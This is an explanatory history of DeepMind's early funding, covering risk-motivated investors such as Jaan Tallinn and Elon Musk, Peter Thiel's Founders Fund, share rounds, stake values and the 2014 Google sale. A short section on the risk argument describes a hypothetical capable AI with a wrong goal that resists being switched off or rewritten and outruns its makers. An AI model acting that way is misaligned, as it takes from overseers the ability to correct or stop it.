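# Early investment in DeepMind by people worried about AI risk, and the 2014 sale to Google

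## DeepMind and the worry about AI risk, 2009 to 2011

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. They set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Google bought the company in January 2014. A few of its early shareholders, mainly the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said they had invested because they thought the technology was dangerous. They were worried about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A "risk-motivated investor" here is someone who gives concern about the dangers of AI as a main reason for buying shares in an AI company.

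Worry about AI risk began before DeepMind was founded and developed among a small circle of researchers, writers and donors who met online and at conferences. DeepMind's founders went to that circle for their first large investment.

### The founders and their aim

Hassabis was born in London in 1976 and at 13 was the second-best chess player in the world for his age. He wrote the hit video game *Theme Park*, then ran his own games studio until he closed it in 2005 and began a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL). According to Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, in The Economist's magazine 1843, Hassabis felt that an understanding of the brain was the last thing he lacked before he could start on AGI. Legg, a New Zealander, had finished a thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008 and was a postdoctoral researcher at UCL when he and Hassabis met in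 2009. Suleyman had known Hassabis since their schooldays and cared more about social problems, including health care, than about theories of intelligence.

In a talk in August 2010, Hassabis explained the technical plan, which was to build software that would teach itself using general methods borrowed from the brain, such as replaying experiences during sleep. One tradition in AI had tried to write down all the rules of thought by hand, but he believed the mind was too subtle for that. Another tried to copy the brain's physical wiring, which he compared to working out how a spreadsheet program functions by examining the transistors. The company's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

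Few investors wanted to fund DeepMind. In Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), an angel investor quotes Hassabis's later recollection that initial funding was "very hard" to find. The investor thinks the refusals were more reasonable than they now look, because DeepMind had no product and no revenue. The field also had a record of broken promises, and confidence in it had collapsed in the 1970s, in what researchers still call an "AI winter". According to Shortform's *The Tim Ferriss Show episode summary* (2026), Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby says that most people saw AI as a dead end when Luke Nosek of the venture firm Founders Fund argued for backing DeepMind.

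Even people who believed in AGI did not promise quick results. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises a poll of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. Their median estimate gave a 10% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test (passing for human in conversation) by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Even the 2040 date was well beyond the ten years or so that a venture fund usually has to return its backers' money. The respondents also shifted their dates by only a few years when asked to imagine $100 billion of extra funding (a typo turned this into $1 billion for some of them). Twenty-one enthusiasts is a small sample, but their answers suggest that people in the field did not think a lack of money was what held AGI back.

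### The risk argument

The argument that alarmed Tallinn has only a few steps, and it needs no machine that hates people.

Humans, rather than chimpanzees, decide what happens on this planet because humans are more capable thinkers. There is no apparent reason why machines could not become more capable than humans. A system good enough at AI research could also work on its own design, and each improved version would be better at making the next improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop, known as recursive self-improvement, in 1965. In an on-stage interview, *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, Tallinn named it as the main idea that had persuaded him.

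The goal that programmers give an AI system may differ from the one they meant. In a stock example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible might use the atoms in human bodies to make them. Programmers can fix such a mistake in ordinary software, but a capable planner with the wrong goal has a reason to stop them, because fewer paper clips will exist if people switch it off or rewrite it. If it is more capable than its makers, it may well succeed. Tallinn compares the makers to blind five-year-olds building a prison for an adult. If that is right, the makers might have no chance to correct their first serious mistake, so they have to work out safe goals before they build the machine. People in the circle called this work "Friendly AI".

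Each step of the argument drew objections at the time, some of them from people who also wanted to build AGI. Ben Goertzel, who had his own AGI project and advised the Singularity Institute, the group most associated with the argument, rejected its strongest form in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). He used "Scary Idea" to mean the claim that anyone who built advanced AGI without a design proven safe would very probably end the human race. Someone could accept that the danger was real and still doubt that this outcome was very probable, or that proof was the right thing to ask for, and Legg's position was close to this.

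### What Legg said

On 31 October 2009 Legg lectured to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. The advance notice, Upcoming's *Machine Super Intelligence*, lists a good deal of mathematics and ends with the question of whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea. Two days after the lecture, Wood (2009) described its final slide in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would run at a petaflop (a thousand trillion operations a second), that researchers would have powerful algorithms to explain and replicate the layered neural networks of the day, and that science would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI. Some would show promising results and get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops, and a program almost at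 human level might suddenly go far beyond it. But Legg expected that there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

In accounts of DeepMind's origins, Hassabis and Legg bonded over a lecture Legg gave in 2009, but there is no evidence that it was this one. Wood's report, written at the time, does show that Legg was describing the catastrophe in public a year before he helped start the company.

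In a blog post from before DeepMind, which *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes, Legg proposed "a kind of AGI VC company" rather than a halt to the work. This parent organisation would back several promising teams, drop those that stalled, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team made serious progress, the effort would turn to making that team's design as safe as possible. Legg criticised the Singularity Institute for wanting a single, centrally coordinated effort towards a provably correct design. He thought that relying on one tightly constrained project was almost certain to fail.

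Legg gave his reasons more fully in written answers to questions in June 2011, when DeepMind was about seven months old. He put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. Asked how likely extinction was within about a year of human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. He doubted that a machine would at first improve rapidly by itself. He thought the people who understood it would more likely scale it up, and that diminishing returns might slow progress. He also saw a chicken-and-egg problem in the demand for safety first, because people can't say much about how to make a system safe until they know how it will work.

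This last point is the main disagreement between the founders and the institute. If safety research needs a real design to work on, careful people should be among the builders, but if it has to be finished before such a design exists, a company like DeepMind only shortens the time left. Legg's plan also depends on somebody noticing when progress becomes serious and having the authority to change course, and he could not settle in a blog post who that would be. He said in 2011 that much more money was needed, but that simply throwing it at the problem might make things worse. He also feared that if governments and large companies became alarmed late and in secret, they could start an arms race.

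### Yudkowsky, the Singularity Summit and Peter Thiel

The institute was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its best-known figure was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who had written more than a thousand essays and posts. He was at first an enthusiast who wanted superintelligence sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) says he realised in 2001 that superintelligence would not necessarily be friendly, and in 2003 that making it friendly would be hard. The institute had given Legg a $10,000 prize for his doctoral work.

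It also organised the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the prospect of machines improving themselves beyond human understanding. Outsiders did not always take it seriously. A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009) heard a talk on AIXI, the mathematical model of ideal intelligence on which Legg had worked, and complained of the "absurdities of the formalism". When the speaker concluded that AGI research had become a form of science, the blogger took this as an admission that the earlier work had not been scientific. But Peter Thiel, a wealthy co-founder of PayPal, backed the Summit, and his foundation also gave money to the institute.

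Hodson writes that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak, and that the August 2010 talk in San Francisco was a pretext for a minute with Thiel. The DeepMind name made its first public appearance on the opening slide. A New York Times account, which Business Insider retells, places the decisive conversation at a party at Thiel's house. Hassabis knew Thiel loved chess and told him that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, two pieces of equal value. Thiel agreed to see all three founders the next day and later invested.

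Those versions emphasise Hassabis's own preparation, but others credit Yudkowsky. According to Millicosm's *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced the pair to Thiel. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also says that Yudkowsky helped connect them. Yudkowsky and Soares write that their institute introduced Hassabis and Legg to "their first major funder" at a conference it had organised, and they list this among the things they now regard with "ambivalence or regret".

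The accounts of an introduction at the Summit, a party and a meeting the day after are compatible. All were published at least nine years after the event, and the later ones may rest on the same few memories. Yudkowsky probably did make the introduction, since people seldom invent a favour they regret, even one that makes them look important. The Summit almost certainly played a part. So the people warning most loudly about AGI helped its most ambitious builders get their first large investment. It came from Thiel, who had told the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear was the Singularity taking too long.

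### How Tallinn came to the subject

Tallinn came to the subject through Yudkowsky's writing. In 2007, after Skype had been sold and with no clear next project, he found Yudkowsky's online essay "Staring into the Singularity". Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a winter 2018 profile, reports that he then wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's writings and put them in order, and spent most of a year reading them. He emailed Yudkowsky to say that preparing for AI beyond human intelligence was "one of the top tasks for humanity". They met in a Panera Bread in Millbrae, California, and talked for four hours. Afterwards Tallinn gave the Singularity Institute $5,000.

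Tallinn has often told the story of meeting Yudkowsky, and his dates barely change. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, a podcast interview from the spring of 2023, he put the meeting "almost exactly 14 years ago", which makes it the spring of 2009, and said he had looked for holes in Yudkowsky's arguments and found none. In April 2026, on the podcast Manifold, he said he had started reading in 2007 or 2008 and had known Hassabis since about 2011. He and Hassabis met when Tallinn walked up to him at a conference.

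Tallinn's meeting with Yudkowsky took place more than a year before DeepMind existed, so Kahn's Fortune article *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (2020) is wrong to say that Tallinn's experience as an investor in DeepMind "first ignited" his concern. Yudkowsky also remembers the meeting, and Nathan Labenz, who first met Tallinn around 2010 and heard him speak at a Singularity Summit, recalls that he was worried from the start about AI running out of control quickly. Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a physicist's blog post written at the time, reports that Tallinn told a conference in Copenhagen on 30 August 2011 that AIs superior to humans would wipe us out.

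Tallinn was already worried about AI risk when he approached Hassabis, and his fund bought shares in DeepMind's later funding rounds with that worry in mind.

### Rounds, stakes and board seats

A young company without revenue raises money by selling new shares in successive rounds, called Series A, B and C, usually at rising prices. Suppose the founders hold 800 shares. In Series A, investors pay £1 million for 200 new shares, or £5,000 each. They now own 20% of a company worth £5 million on paper. In Series B, other investors pay £4 million for 250 new shares, or £16,000 each. There are now 1,250 shares, so the Series A investors' stake has fallen to 16%, though its value has risen from £1 million to £3.2 million. This fall in percentage ownership is called dilution, and it has also reduced the founders' stake from 80% to 64%.

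Somebody who bought 25 of the Series B shares would have paid £400,000 for 2% of the company. Unless a contract grants special rights, the owner of such a small stake can neither force a decision nor block one. A board seat gives an investor more influence. The biography published with *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020* describes Tallinn as a former investor director of DeepMind, meaning a board member who comes from one of the investors. Such a director sees the company's papers, questions its managers and has a vote, usually one among several. The law also requires directors to act for the good of the company, which may differ from the good of the investor or of the world.

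### Timeline, 2009 to January 2014

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Tallinn meets Yudkowsky in California |
| 2009 | Hassabis and Legg meet at University College London |
| 31 October 2009 | Legg presents his "Halloween scenario" at Birkbeck College |
| August 2010 | Hassabis speaks at the Singularity Summit and seeks out Thiel |
| 15 November 2010 | Official founding date of DeepMind |
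| June 2011 | Legg calls AI his number one risk for the century |
| 30 August 2011 | Tallinn warns a physics conference in Copenhagen about superior AI |
| About 2011 | Tallinn introduces himself to Hassabis |
| 2011 to 2013 | DeepMind sells more shares; Tallinn's fund and Musk become shareholders |
| 2012 | Tallinn co-founds the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge |
| 2013 | Hassabis spends much of the year negotiating with Google |
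| December 2013 | DeepMind shows a leading AI conference a program that taught itself Atari games |
| 26 January 2014 | Google confirms that it is buying DeepMind |

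## The funding rounds: who invested, how much and what they earned

DeepMind sold new shares to outside investors in three main rounds between February 2011 and the end of 2013. Peter Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, led the first round and still held far more shares than any other known investor when Google bought the company. Tallinn and Musk invested later and together held about 4% of the company at the time of the acquisition.

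The most reliable dates come from Companies House, the British government's register of companies. British companies must notify it when they issue shares or change directors, and in those years they also filed an annual list of shareholders. The notices do not label the rounds A, B and C, so matching notices to rounds takes some inference. Most of the sums come from journalists and biographers and are less certain than the dates.

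### Series A, February 2011

DeepMind issued its series A shares on 25 February 2011, two days after Luke Nosek of Founders Fund joined the board. According to Hodson, DeepMind raised £2 million, of which Thiel put in £1.4 million (70%). Hassabis later called Thiel the company's first "major" investor. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* reports Hassabis's recollection that Thiel wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley and had never before invested outside the United States. The founders persuaded him that there were good reasons to stay in London.

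The £2 million that Hodson reports makes sense as the size of the series A alone, which would be only about 6% of all the money DeepMind raised. His wording could suggest that it was the total, but it can't be. The company issued shares on at least seven later dates, and press reports put the total at over $50 million. Hodson also writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash when it sold itself to Google, and a company approaching 100 employees would not have had much left of £2 million after three years.

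Neither Tallinn nor Musk invested in the series A. Thiel had given money to the Singularity Institute, but he wanted AGI sooner, so he does not count here as a risk-motivated investor. If he is excluded, none of the known series A money came from people worried about AI risk.

### Series B and the mistake about Tallinn

Wikipedia and other accounts list Tallinn among the series A investors, but he has said he did not take part in that round. When an online post said that he and Thiel had funded DeepMind, he replied that the sentence was "moderately misleading" and that his investment fund had first invested in series B, bought again in series C and ended up with roughly 1% of the shares.

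Companies House records support him. They show that Tallinn joined the board on 23 December 2011, ten months after series A. DeepMind issued its next batch of shares five days later, on 28 December, and two more batches on 24 February and 12 March 2012. Nosek had also joined the board just before the series A shares were issued. Anyone who saw Tallinn's name on the board and knew he was an early backer could easily have assumed that he was there from the beginning.

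Tallinn's fund bought its first DeepMind shares after the series A, when the company had already been spending Thiel's money for most of a year. If Tallinn had invested in the series A, he would have helped DeepMind get started when hardly anyone else would fund it.

The dates of the series B round are known with much more certainty than its size. Judging by the arithmetic below, Founders Fund may well have bought more shares in the round, but the amount Tallinn's fund paid is not public.

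### Series C and Musk

DeepMind issued no shares for a year after March 2012. Companies House lists four share issues in 2013, on 28 March, 16 April, 14 June and 2 December. These were probably series C, although some, particularly the last, may have been something else, such as shares for staff. The December issue came less than two months before the sale. By then Hassabis had been negotiating with Google for most of the year.

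A new director, Bart Swanson, joined the board on 11 June 2013, three days before the June share issue. The filing gives his occupation only as "executive", but the timing suggests he represented an investor. He may have come from Horizons Ventures, a Hong Kong firm co-founded by Solina Chau that invests Li Ka-shing's fortune. Horizons was the other sizeable venture firm, besides Founders Fund, that the press named among DeepMind's backers in January 2014. Daily Research News' *Google Buys AI Start-Up DeepMind* (2014) mentions it alongside Founders Fund and Tallinn. How much Horizons invested and how large a stake it held are unknown.

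Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson says that Musk invested $5 million, but the date is less clear. If Musk bought newly issued shares, he did so either by mid-March 2012 or after late March 2013, because DeepMind issued none in between. The price he seems to have paid makes the later date more likely. He could also have bought existing shares from another holder, a purchase that would not appear in the list of new issues.

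DeepMind also had smaller backers. City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* names Nick D'Aloisio, then at Yahoo, and LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people and organisations, lists the technology entrepreneur Scott Banister and the investment firm Tao Capital Partners. Founders Fund had more shares than Hassabis, so City AM is wrong to describe it as a small investor.

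### What Google paid

Google confirmed the purchase but would not give a price, so reporters relied on their sources, and their figures differed. Dawn's *Google buys artificial intelligence startup in UK* (2014) reported $500 million on 27 January 2014. A day later Daily Research News reported $400 million to $500 million, while City AM's headline put the price at £400 million. Hodson and Pulse give $600 million, and Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, gives $650 million.

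Some of these figures are the same price in different currencies. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepMind* equates £400 million with $650 million, a rate of about $1.63 to the pound. Robohub's *Google adds to DeepMind, acquiring 2 UK startups* (October 2014) put the price at $643 million, which is £400 million at about $1.61. That was close to the rate at the time, so the figure is probably a new conversion of the £400 million. Pulse converted $600 million to £463 million using an exchange rate from after the pound had fallen, so its figure is well above any price in pounds reported at the time of the sale.

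That leaves roughly $400 million, $500 million and $650 million as separate claims. The number 400 appears in both currencies, which has added to the confusion. Sherwood News was still using the $400 million figure in May 2026, in *Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's CEO and founder, was also an early Anthropic investor*.

The best support for the $650 million price is the amount Hassabis received. Knowles reports that he made $136 million from the sale. According to the shareholder list that Pulse used, he owned 3,435,605 of 16,406,358 shares, or 20.9%, which would be worth $136 million at that price. His shares would have brought him about $126 million at a price of $600 million and about $84 million at $400 million.

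This would be close to proof if the two numbers were independent, but Mallaby may have calculated Hassabis's proceeds by multiplying the percentage by the price. Still, Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for the book, and Hassabis knew what he had been paid. Hodson's estimate that Hassabis's stock was worth around £100 million also fits if Hodson converted from dollars at the 2019 exchange rate. The January 2014 figures came from reporters working within a day or two of the announcement. The best-supported price is $650 million, or £400 million, and $600 million may be a rounded version of it.

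### What each stake was worth

The table applies the $650 million price to the share counts in Pulse. The row for Tallinn's fund rests on his own "about 1%".

| Shareholder | Shares | Part of the company | Value at $650 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $178 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $136 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $34 million |
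| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $29 million |
| Elon Musk's trust | 505,051 | 3.1% | $20 million |
| Jaan Tallinn's fund | about 164,000 | about 1% | about $6.5 million |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.1% | $0.5 million |
| All others | about 6.2 million | about 38% | about $245 million |

Thiel's fund owned 27.4% of DeepMind's shares, more than any one of the three co-founders but less than the 30.7% (5,039,683 shares) they owned together. Pulse writes that the fund owned more shares than "all three" co-founders, which is true only if they are counted separately.

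The values are approximate, but the following uncertainties are unlikely to turn a 3% stake into a 10% one. Investors in a start-up often hold shares with special rights to be paid first, and DeepMind changed the rights attached to some of its shares in December 2013. Pulse notes that the founders may have held options as well as shares, and any options exercised at the sale would have reduced everyone else's percentage. Part of the price may also have been pay for staying on. Hodson writes that five years after the sale, the founders and early employees were still approaching the end of their "earn-out", the period they had to stay to collect their money from it.

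#### Thiel's return

Hodson reports that Thiel and other early investors earned a 5,000% return. A gain of that size would have turned £1.4 million into about £71 million, including the original investment. That is $116 million at the exchange rate at the time of the sale, or about 18% of $650 million.

Founders Fund's shares, however, were worth about $178 million. If £1.4 million had bought all of them, the fund would have made 78 times its money, well above Hodson's figure. Most likely, Thiel's £1.4 million bought only part of the holding. On Hodson's figures, it would have bought about 2.9 million of the 4.5 million shares, and the fund would have bought the other 1.6 million in later rounds at higher prices. The 5,000% would then be the return on a series A share, and the fund's return on its whole investment in DeepMind would be lower. The split between early and late shares is calculated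 from the 5,000% figure, which is a round number, so the split is only approximate.

#### Musk's return

The shareholder list gives the number of Musk's shares but not what he paid for them, so his return can't be calculated from it. If the 5,000% figure is about right, a series A share cost roughly 48 pence, and Google paid about £24 for it three years later. Musk's 505,051 shares would have cost about £240,000 at the series A price and over £12 million at Google's price, so his return could have been anything from nothing to fiftyfold.

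If the $5 million Isaacson reports was Musk's whole investment, Musk paid almost exactly $9.90 a share for his 505,051 shares. At that price, $5 million buys 505,050.5 shares, which rounds up to the number on the list. A random share count would rarely give a price so close to a whole number of cents, so the match is good evidence that Isaacson has the sum right and that Musk bought all his shares at once.

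Google paid about $39.60 a share. On these figures, Musk roughly quadrupled his money, from $5 million to $20 million. A price of $9.90 a share also values DeepMind at around $160 million, which is more plausible for 2013 than for early 2012, about a year after it sold shares at 48 pence.

#### Tallinn's return

At a sale price of $650 million, the 1% stake held by Tallinn's fund was worth $6.5 million. The fund's return is unknown because its entry prices are unknown. If it paid no more in either round than Musk's price of $9.90 a share, its roughly 164,000 shares cost at most $1.6 million, a small investment for someone who had helped build Skype. The fund would then have made at least four times its money, and perhaps much more, because its series B shares were probably cheaper.

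### How much of the money came from people worried about AI

Musk (3.1%) and Tallinn (1%) together held about 4.1% of DeepMind's shares, worth about $26.5 million at the sale. Founders Fund held more than six times as much.

Musk and Tallinn supplied a larger percentage of DeepMind's funding than they held of its shares, because they invested late and paid more per share. Musk invested $5 million and Tallinn at most $1.6 million, which adds up to at most $6.6 million. That was a substantial sum for a company without revenue, but it was only about 13% of a $50 million total, and probably somewhat less, since press reports put the total at "over" $50 million.

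The 4% figure is more reliable than the 13%. Most of it is Musk's stake, which comes from a document that DeepMind had to file by law. DeepMind's last annual list before the sale described its shareholders on 23 September 2013, and the company issued more shares that December. If Pulse's counts come from the September list, Musk's true percentage at the sale was slightly lower. Tallinn's part comes from a rounded figure he mentioned in passing, but even if he was wrong by a factor of two, the total would be only about 5%. The 13% depends on a biographer's figure, a press estimate of the total and an assumption about what Tallinn paid, and it could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

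The answer could change depending on which investors are counted as worried about AI risk. About 38% of the shares belonged to people and firms whose individual holdings are not in Pulse's account, and some of them may have had private worries about AI. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, became one of the best-known people warning about AI in 2023, nine years after the sale, but his stake was less than 0.1%. Founders Fund is the only case that would change the result much. Counting it as risk-motivated, because of Thiel's gifts to Yudkowsky's institute, would put the risk-motivated share at over 31%. But Thiel was impatient for AGI, which was close to the opposite of Tallinn's concern.

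## The reasons the investors gave

Tallinn, Musk and Founders Fund all gained when Google bought DeepMind, so we can't tell from the returns why any of them invested. Their explanations mix four aims. One is to watch a dangerous technology from close by. Another is to have a voice, which means that the company's leaders listen to the investor, who has no power to decide. A third is displacement, which means taking up room in a funding round that an investor indifferent to safety would otherwise have filled. The fourth is profit. An investor can have several of these aims at once, but each needs different conditions to succeed.

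### Tallinn's rule

Tallinn explained the rule most fully on the podcast Manifold in 2024. The host asked whether he ever went to the AI company Anthropic, another of his investments, and told its chief executive to stop. Tallinn said that wouldn't work. His strategy was to "have a voice in a company and displace investors that do not care". He said he was always a small investor because his main constraint was to avoid acceleration, which means making powerful AI arrive sooner.

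He had described parts of the rule a year earlier. In April 2023 he stressed displacement, saying "I want to displace money that doesn't care" in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. That spring he talked more about voice on The Cognitive Revolution. He said he had hoped that his name as a Skype founder would get him "a foot in the door" at companies developing potentially dangerous things, and that he tried to hold "just enough to have a voice". He said he had invested in companies doing fundamental AI research to gain some influence over them, not to make money.

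#### What displacement needs

Displacement works only if the round would have filled anyway. Suppose a company wants to raise £4 million and other investors are ready to supply all of it. If a worried investor takes £400,000 of the shares, the others buy £400,000 less, and the company ends up with the same money and slightly different owners. If the others would supply only £3.6 million, the worried investor displaces nobody, and the company has an extra £400,000 to spend on researchers and computers. If they would supply £3.8 million, half of the £400,000 displaces other money and half is extra.

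The displaced investor must also be someone who would have done harm, perhaps by pushing for a rushed product. Replacing a shareholder who would have held 1% and never spoken up achieves very little. The displaced investor may also put the money into a competing AI company instead.

A small stake limits the harm if the investment gives the company extra money instead of displacing other investors' money. But it also limits the displacement. In a full round, a larger purchase displaces more money from investors indifferent to AI risk without accelerating the company, so an investor who was sure of displacement should buy as much as possible. One who deliberately stays small must suspect that some of the money is extra. With about 1% of DeepMind, Tallinn's fund can't have changed much about who owned the company, so the case for his investment rests mostly on the voice it gave him.

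#### What voice needs

A shareholder this small can't outvote anyone, so the investor can influence the company only if the founders want the investor's advice and still want it when following it requires a large sacrifice.

Tallinn explained on The Cognitive Revolution how he tried to earn this position. He told founders that he was investing his own money and had no boss, whereas venture capitalists answer to the people whose money they manage, so he could give up a profit if that did some good. He promised to take the founders' side if they felt uneasy about something, such as a defence contract that another investor might push them to accept. He said founders usually liked this.

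The offer helps founders who want to be more careful than their investors, but it does much less to restrain founders who want to go faster than Tallinn thinks safe. It was reasonable at DeepMind, since Legg already ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, but it left Tallinn dependent on the founders' caution.

An investor can also lose influence as a company grows. Tallinn said on Manifold in 2026 that each stakeholder had less and less say as Anthropic's board expanded, and that events moved too fast to follow from another city.

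#### Whether he held the rule at the time

These explanations date from at least nine years after the sale and more than eleven years after Tallinn's fund first bought DeepMind shares. No known statement of the rule dates from 2011 to 2014. Tallinn may have followed it from the start, or it may be a tidy description he came up with later.

There is much better evidence that he was worried when he invested. He gave his warning in Copenhagen less than four months before he joined DeepMind's board. The Lifeboat Foundation, a charity concerned with existential risks, gave him an award in 2012 and described him as one of the Singularity Institute's ten largest donors since 2010. According to Popular Science, he also spent close to $200,000 that year on starting the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He was paying people to study the danger at about the time his fund was buying shares in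 a company that might create it. This fits the rule, but he could have done the same without having thought about displacement or set a limit on his stake.

The board seat is the best sign that he wanted influence over the company. Directors take on work and legal duties that someone who only hoped a small holding would gain value could have left to others. But DeepMind, a young London company, had its own reasons to want a founder of Skype on its board, so the idea may not have been his.

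The small size of Tallinn's stake is weaker evidence. By 2023 he had about 180 investments, and someone who spreads money that widely will usually own small parts of companies, whatever he thinks about AI. Around the time he invested in DeepMind, he also backed Vicarious, another company trying to build AGI. He may have wanted access to both companies, or he may have been diversifying as start-up investors normally do.

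A remark he made on stage in 2018 gives some support to his claim that he invested for influence and not for money. He said that AGI companies typically promised to do fundamental research and then turn the results into a commercial advantage, and that this "almost never works". Someone who believed that in 2011 would not have picked DeepMind as an easy way to make money. But he made the remark after DeepMind had paid off, and he may have thought differently when he bought the shares.

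Tallinn has not always been a small investor, either. Semafor reports that he led Anthropic's $124 million series A, and the leader of a round normally negotiates its terms and is one of its largest buyers. Tallinn told Semafor that he had mixed feelings because he was glad to see a company focused on safety but feared that another competitor would speed up the race. Instead of taking a board seat himself, he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute, who would represent his worries. So he was willing to relax the limit on size when he trusted the founders enough. His DeepMind stake did stay small, either because of a rule or because of what he could afford and what the founders offered him.

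### Musk and the visit to SpaceX

Tallinn was worried about AI risk before he met Hassabis. Musk seems to have got much of his worry from Hassabis, who was looking for investors at the time.

Musk and Hassabis talked at SpaceX in 2012, in the factory canteen according to Isaacson's biography of Musk, published in September 2023. Musk said that people on Mars could keep human consciousness alive if Earth suffered a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of dangers. Musk was silent for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested in DeepMind to monitor it.

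The New York Times published its version that December. As Business Insider India's *Elon Musk invested in Deep Mind after its founder told him that* (2023) retells it, the conversation followed a tour of SpaceX's headquarters. Hassabis said the Mars plan would work only if AI did not follow people there and destroy the colony too. Musk was dumbfounded, and soon afterwards he invested to learn more about the technology.

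The two accounts agree on the place, the year and Musk's reason for investing, but differ on what Hassabis argued. In one, AI is another danger on Earth, which adds to the case for building rockets. In the Times version, AI could follow people to Mars, so rockets are no protection and anyone who accepts the argument has to do something about AI itself. Buying shares in an AI company makes more sense as a response to that argument.

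Both accounts appeared 11 years after the visit and probably depend on the memories of Hassabis and Musk. But Musk used the Mars argument in public in June 2014. When a CNBC presenter suggested escaping to Mars, Musk replied that AI would chase people there "pretty quickly". He may have picked up the idea elsewhere, but nobody made it up for the books and articles of 2023. Isaacson's shorter version may leave the argument out.

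Musk probably bought his shares in 2013, months after the visit, so "soon afterwards" may be misleading. The minute of silence in the canteen may have started his interest, but he had plenty of time to consider the investment as he would any other.

#### "Keep an eye on"

Musk explained his reasons in the same CNBC interview, which Shen (2017) quotes in *Elon Musk Invented Neuralink Because He's Worried About a Terminator-Style Attack*. He said he had invested in DeepMind because he liked to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence", not to make a return. He brought up the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer network tries to exterminate humanity, and said "we should try to make sure the outcomes are good, not bad."

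This statement came much closer to the events than Tallinn's explanations of his rule, but still almost five months after the sale. If the figures for his stake are right, Musk had already roughly quadrupled his money, so he gave up nothing by saying that profit had not been the point. His claim is more believable because a gain of about $15 million was small for a man who was running Tesla and SpaceX.

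Watching helps only if the investor learns something that outsiders don't know, learns it early enough and can act on it. Shares alone provide little of this. A shareholder in a private British company is entitled to its annual accounts, but these don't show how close a program is to human ability. To learn that, an investor needs a contractual right to information, a board seat or the founders' goodwill. Musk seems to have relied on goodwill. He also had no clear plan for using what he learned. When CNBC asked what he could do about the dangers, he answered, "I don't know."

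#### What Musk did

According to Millicosm, Musk brought DeepMind to Google's attention by boasting about his small stake to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive. Musk then tried to buy DeepMind. A blog summary of Mallaby's biography (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that he told Hassabis, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", and worked with Nosek to raise the money.

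Musk's attempt to obstruct Google's purchase supports his statement that he did not invest for the money. An investor who cared only about the return would have had little reason to resist an offer of four times what he had paid. But the attempt went well beyond keeping an eye on AI. By the end of 2013 he wanted a say in who controlled DeepMind, and he was prepared to own it himself.

Musk may have been trying to protect humanity, or to stop a rival from getting ahead of him. Mallaby appears to suspect the second. In a passage quoted in a review on the forum LessWrong, he writes that Musk was still bitter a year later and wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't be the one to do it. Either fear of the technology or a desire to have it for himself would explain why Musk tried to buy DeepMind, and he may have had both motives.

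### Thiel, Nosek and Founders Fund

Thiel, DeepMind's largest early backer, wanted AGI and saw speeding it up as one of the benefits of investing, whereas Tallinn was trying to speed it up as little as possible. Hodson reports that when Thiel told the 2009 Singularity Summit he feared the Singularity would come too late, he was thinking about the economy, which he believed needed new technology to avoid decline.

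Thiel's donations complicate the contrast with Tallinn. Popular Science reports that by 2018 Thiel's foundation had given $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute, while Tallinn had given a little over $600,000. Thiel's larger gifts don't necessarily mean he was more worried, because the institute's Summit brought together people who longed for superintelligence and people who dreaded it. A donor who thought superintelligence was important and wanted it soon could support both the institute and DeepMind. Thiel's own words in 2009 are better evidence of what he wanted than the size of his gifts.

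Money was also a reason. According to the LessWrong review, Mallaby writes that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else believed in AGI. By late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing more, because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds the complaint about being too mainstream "bizarre" for 2012, when few people took AGI seriously.

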